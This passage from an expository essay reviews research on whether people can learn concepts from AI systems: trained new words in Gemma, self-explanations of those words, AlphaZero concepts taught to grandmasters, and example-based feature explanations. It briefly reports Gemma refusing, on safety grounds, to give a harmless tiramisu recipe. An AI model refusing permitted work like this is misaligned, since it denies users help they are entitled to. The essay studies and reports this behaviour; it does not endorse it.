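Hewitt and colleagues therefore train the model's side of the word. The method adds a row to the model's input table, which holds an *embedding* (a list of numbers) for each token:

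1. Add a new word and give it a starting embedding, which may be a copy of an existing word's.
2. Write prompts that use the word in ordinary sentences, such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" followed by a request for a response of the new kind.
3. Pair each prompt with a response that has the intended property and another that lacks it.
4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model is more likely to produce responses with the property.

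The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Soft prompting, an older technique, also trains embeddings, but it attaches them to every input. With a new word, users decide when to use it and what to combine it with.

The position paper reports three small experiments with Google's Gemma models. In one, a new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". The ordinary model never met the length limits on the test prompts, but many responses did when the prompt used the new word. The prompt still gave the limit in plain English, so the new word helped the model follow an instruction that was already clear to people.

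In another experiment, a new word stood for variety. The training data favored answers that differed from earlier answers to the same question. The model then had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Without the new word, the model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of success even after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

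The remaining experiment was an attempt to get a concept out of the model. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and the new word was trained to stand for whatever distinguished the highest-scoring response from the lowest. The model wrote effusively when asked for a response that was extremely good in this sense. When asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused on safety grounds to give a recipe for tiramisu, although it had not been trained on the negated word. Gemma gave the first kind of response an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

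The difference in scores is small partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4. But anyone who reads the responses can describe this notion of quality in ordinary words, as something like "effusive, and not a refusal", so the experiment doesn't reveal a concept that people lack.

### Asking a model to define its new word

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple properties of a response, such as being short or flattering, then asked Gemma-3-4B to explain the words. For the word that meant wrong answers, the model wrote that such answers show "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The training data for that word contained wrong answers but no descriptions of them.

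A model's account of its own word could easily be invented, so they put each account to the test. They removed the new word from the prompt, inserted the explanation in its place, and measured how much of the effect remained. The score is

(result − ordinary result) / (training examples − ordinary result)

For example, ordinary responses had a flattery rating of 1.6 and the training examples had 8.5, so a prompt that produced a rating of 5.05 would score 50%. A score above 100% means the responses went further than the examples.

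| Property | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model wrote the longer descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. On average, the descriptions did slightly worse than the new words, but only because of one property, the frequent use of "like". Without it, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. Existing words were enough for these properties, since even that one can be described in English as "use the word 'like' often", but the stronger model failed to find that description.

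In an informal experiment with a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" among the word's synonyms. When the team added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One response, a recipe for tiramisu, began by listing the ingredients as one-word sentences. The instruction also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The paper calls such words *machine-only synonyms* because they affect models consistently but seem, to people, unrelated to the original word.

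Calling "lack" a "machine-only" synonym may be too strong. The word suggests that something is missing, so a person who received the same odd request might also keep the answer short. The claim that people don't share the synonym seems to rest on the researchers' own surprise, and asking people would be an easy way to test it.

Other synonyms may reflect how the training started. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The embedding for flattery began as a copy of the one for "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "unmatched". The trained embeddings seem to have kept some of their original meaning, which the model described along with what training had added. Still, asking for a "precise" answer produced 48% of the intended shortening, so the words do have effects that few readers would predict.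 A label written by a language model could therefore work very well when another model tests it and still mislead people.

The team also trained a word for answers that Gemini rates as more probable than the answer Gemma would normally give. This property is easy to state, but a reader couldn't recognise it by looking at an answer. The trained word produced it in 67% of responses, while five examples in the prompt produced it in only 28%. A feature label would fail if it described a property in a way that gave people no means of sorting new cases.

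### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares searching for new concepts in AlphaZero to looking for a needle in a haystack.

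AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game, and it may prefer a line that gives up a pawn to one that keeps it. Schut and colleagues used convex optimisation to find a direction in the network's activations that scores positions in the preferred line higher than positions in the rejected one. In convex optimisation, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Their method also favours directions that use few of the numbers in the activation.

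Many of the directions it finds are of no use to a chess player, so the team applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They collected positions where the concept was strongly present and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on the full program's choices there. They kept the concept if this helped the weaker version to choose the same moves as the full program in new positions of the same kind.
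- **Novelty.** They checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than activations from human games. If so, they treated the concept as new.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero with a collection of recorded games. It can show that an idea rarely appears in how people play, but not that no player ever had it.

Four grandmasters, all winners of world championship titles, then each tried to find the best moves in puzzles chosen to illustrate the concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. They learned from positions and moves, without a name or definition for any of the concepts.

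With only four people, chance is hard to exclude. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. Individual scores on short tests are noisy too. Suppose a player solves 4 of 12 puzzles before the lesson and 7 of 12 after it. Even if a player's ability hadn't changed, their score would rise by at least that much roughly one time in seven.

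The study also had no control group. The players may have improved because they got used to this kind of puzzle, or because they noticed that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves. A better design would teach one concept to half the players and another to the rest, then test everyone on both. Practice would help equally with either concept, so if players did better on the one they had been taught, that would be evidence that they had learned it.

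Finding the right move is also only indirect evidence that a player has the concept, since a player can choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason. The concepts had already passed a test of teachability, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. That test may have removed the concepts people would find hardest.

The result is still worth taking seriously, because these players were already close to the limit of human knowledge of chess and had little left to learn from ordinary instruction. The study makes it plausible that examples can convey something that nobody had put into words, but it doesn't show that words would have failed. A grandmaster who has learned one of the concepts might explain it to a colleague in familiar terms, such as giving up a pawn now to restrict the opponent's pieces later.

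### Examples in place of a label

The natural way to show a feature of an image network, instead of naming it, is to present the pictures that activate it. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) compared such examples with written labels, using dictionary features from two image networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

The judge was GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images. It received an explanation of a feature and two new photographs, and had to choose which photograph activated the feature more. The network represented the two photographs similarly overall, but they differed sharply in how strongly they activated the feature, so the judge couldn't rely on general resemblance. Guessing would be right half the time. Each test used 1,000 features, with five pairs of photographs for each.

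These are the results for DINOv3. The same language model wrote the sentences after looking at the photographs that activated each feature most.

| Photographs | One sentence | Strongest examples | Strongest and weakest examples | Both, plus edited images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (NABirds) | 62.8% | 66.3% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.0% | 64.3% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| Cars | 61.5% | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
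| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 74.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

Examples worked better than the sentence in every row and in all four tests with SigLIP 2. The advantage was 3.5 to 5.9 points for birds and cars but less than one point for everyday objects. We would expect this if English is less suited to describing fine differences between similar birds than differences between a bird and a bus.

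The edited images are made by weakening or strengthening a feature in the network's representation of a photograph, then turning the result back into a picture. For one feature, the strongest examples all showed birds with pale tails, so the feature could have been responding to the tail's colour, the tail's position or the bird being in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail whiter, which suggested that it was responding to colour. Adding edited images to the other examples raised accuracy in seven of the eight tests, by at most 1.8 points for birds and 1.6 for cars. These gains come from adding edited images, not from using images instead of text.

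Edited images aren't fully reliable either. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the network, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

The main comparison between text and images is slightly unfair to text in the last two columns, because the sentence was based only on the strongest examples. A smaller test with 200 bird features corrected this by using a new sentence written from each set of pictures. With only the strongest examples, images scored 63.4% and text 62.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. With the strongest, weakest and edited pictures, images scored 72.9% and text 67.1%. The writer had seen the same pictures as the judge, so the gap suggests that the sentence left out a good deal of the information in them.

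That loss partly supports the claim that no short phrase suffices. But the instructions called for exactly one concise sentence, and a paragraph might have avoided the loss. The scores also vary a lot with the choice of features. In another test of 200 bird features from the same network, the strongest examples alone scored 70.6% instead of 63.4%. And because the judge was a language model, the study can't show whether people would learn more from the pictures than from the sentence.

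### From pointing to sorting

Explaining a feature with examples resembles the conceptualist's reply about colour, in which a person points to a chip and thinks "that shade". Someone who doesn't know a word for a feature can point to a group of photographs and think "what those have in common". But the photographs may have dozens of things in common, while a chip has one obvious shade. For example, the stripes that matched a "CEO" direction turned out to be pinstripes, and the birds with pale tails were often in flight. Photographs that *don't* activate the feature help exclude such alternatives, which may be why adding them improved the judge's accuracy more than anything else.

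Philosophers disagree about whether a demonstrative concept has to remain usable once the sample is gone. A label for a feature must, because its purpose is to help people with new cases. A person who has grasped the feature should therefore be able to sort new cases correctly, including similar ones that don't activate it. Neither study quite tested this, because the grandmasters had to find moves instead of sorting positions, and GPT-5.6-Terra could look back at the examples while it judged each pair.

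People who have learned to sort from examples could also write descriptions, of any length, for others to sort by. This would help to distinguish a missing phrase from a missing concept. If the others can sort only after seeing the examples themselves, the first group has probably learned a concept that it can't yet convey in words.

Failure to learn from examples would be harder to interpret, because it depends on the learner. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of each simple property in a prompt instead of training a new word. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned the properties quite well, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B did far worse. People can name all of these properties, so Gemma's poor performance was not due to missing human concepts.

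### Patterns that people can't see

Pointing to examples seems to require that the learner can perceive what they have in common. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image networks rely partly on patterns that people can't perceive. Their evidence came from *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer.

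"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers gave each photograph in a collection a new label, chosen at random, and altered the photograph slightly so that a network would class it that way. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered so that the network classed it as a cat, and labelled "cat". To a person, the new labels look meaningless. Yet a new network trained only on this collection correctly identified more than 60% of ordinary, unaltered photographs, when guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. What people can see in the altered photographs gave no clue to the labels, so the network must have learned from the slight changes. Because what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs, these must contain similar patterns.

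If that is right, someone could study a thousand examples of such a feature and never learn to sort them. But the problem might be people's eyesight rather than their concepts. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they have a concept of it and detect it with instruments. A program could exaggerate the hidden patterns until people could see them, as Gu and colleagues did for the pale tail. The hardest case would be a pattern whose examples people still couldn't sort after a program had made it visible.

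Later work complicates the finding but does not overturn the experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the hidden patterns are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. The patterns may therefore be specific to networks trained to assign labels, rather than general properties of cats and dogs that people miss.

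People may have some sensitivity to the patterns. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The photograph did not have to resemble a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They were far from reliable, but practice might improve this slight sensitivity.
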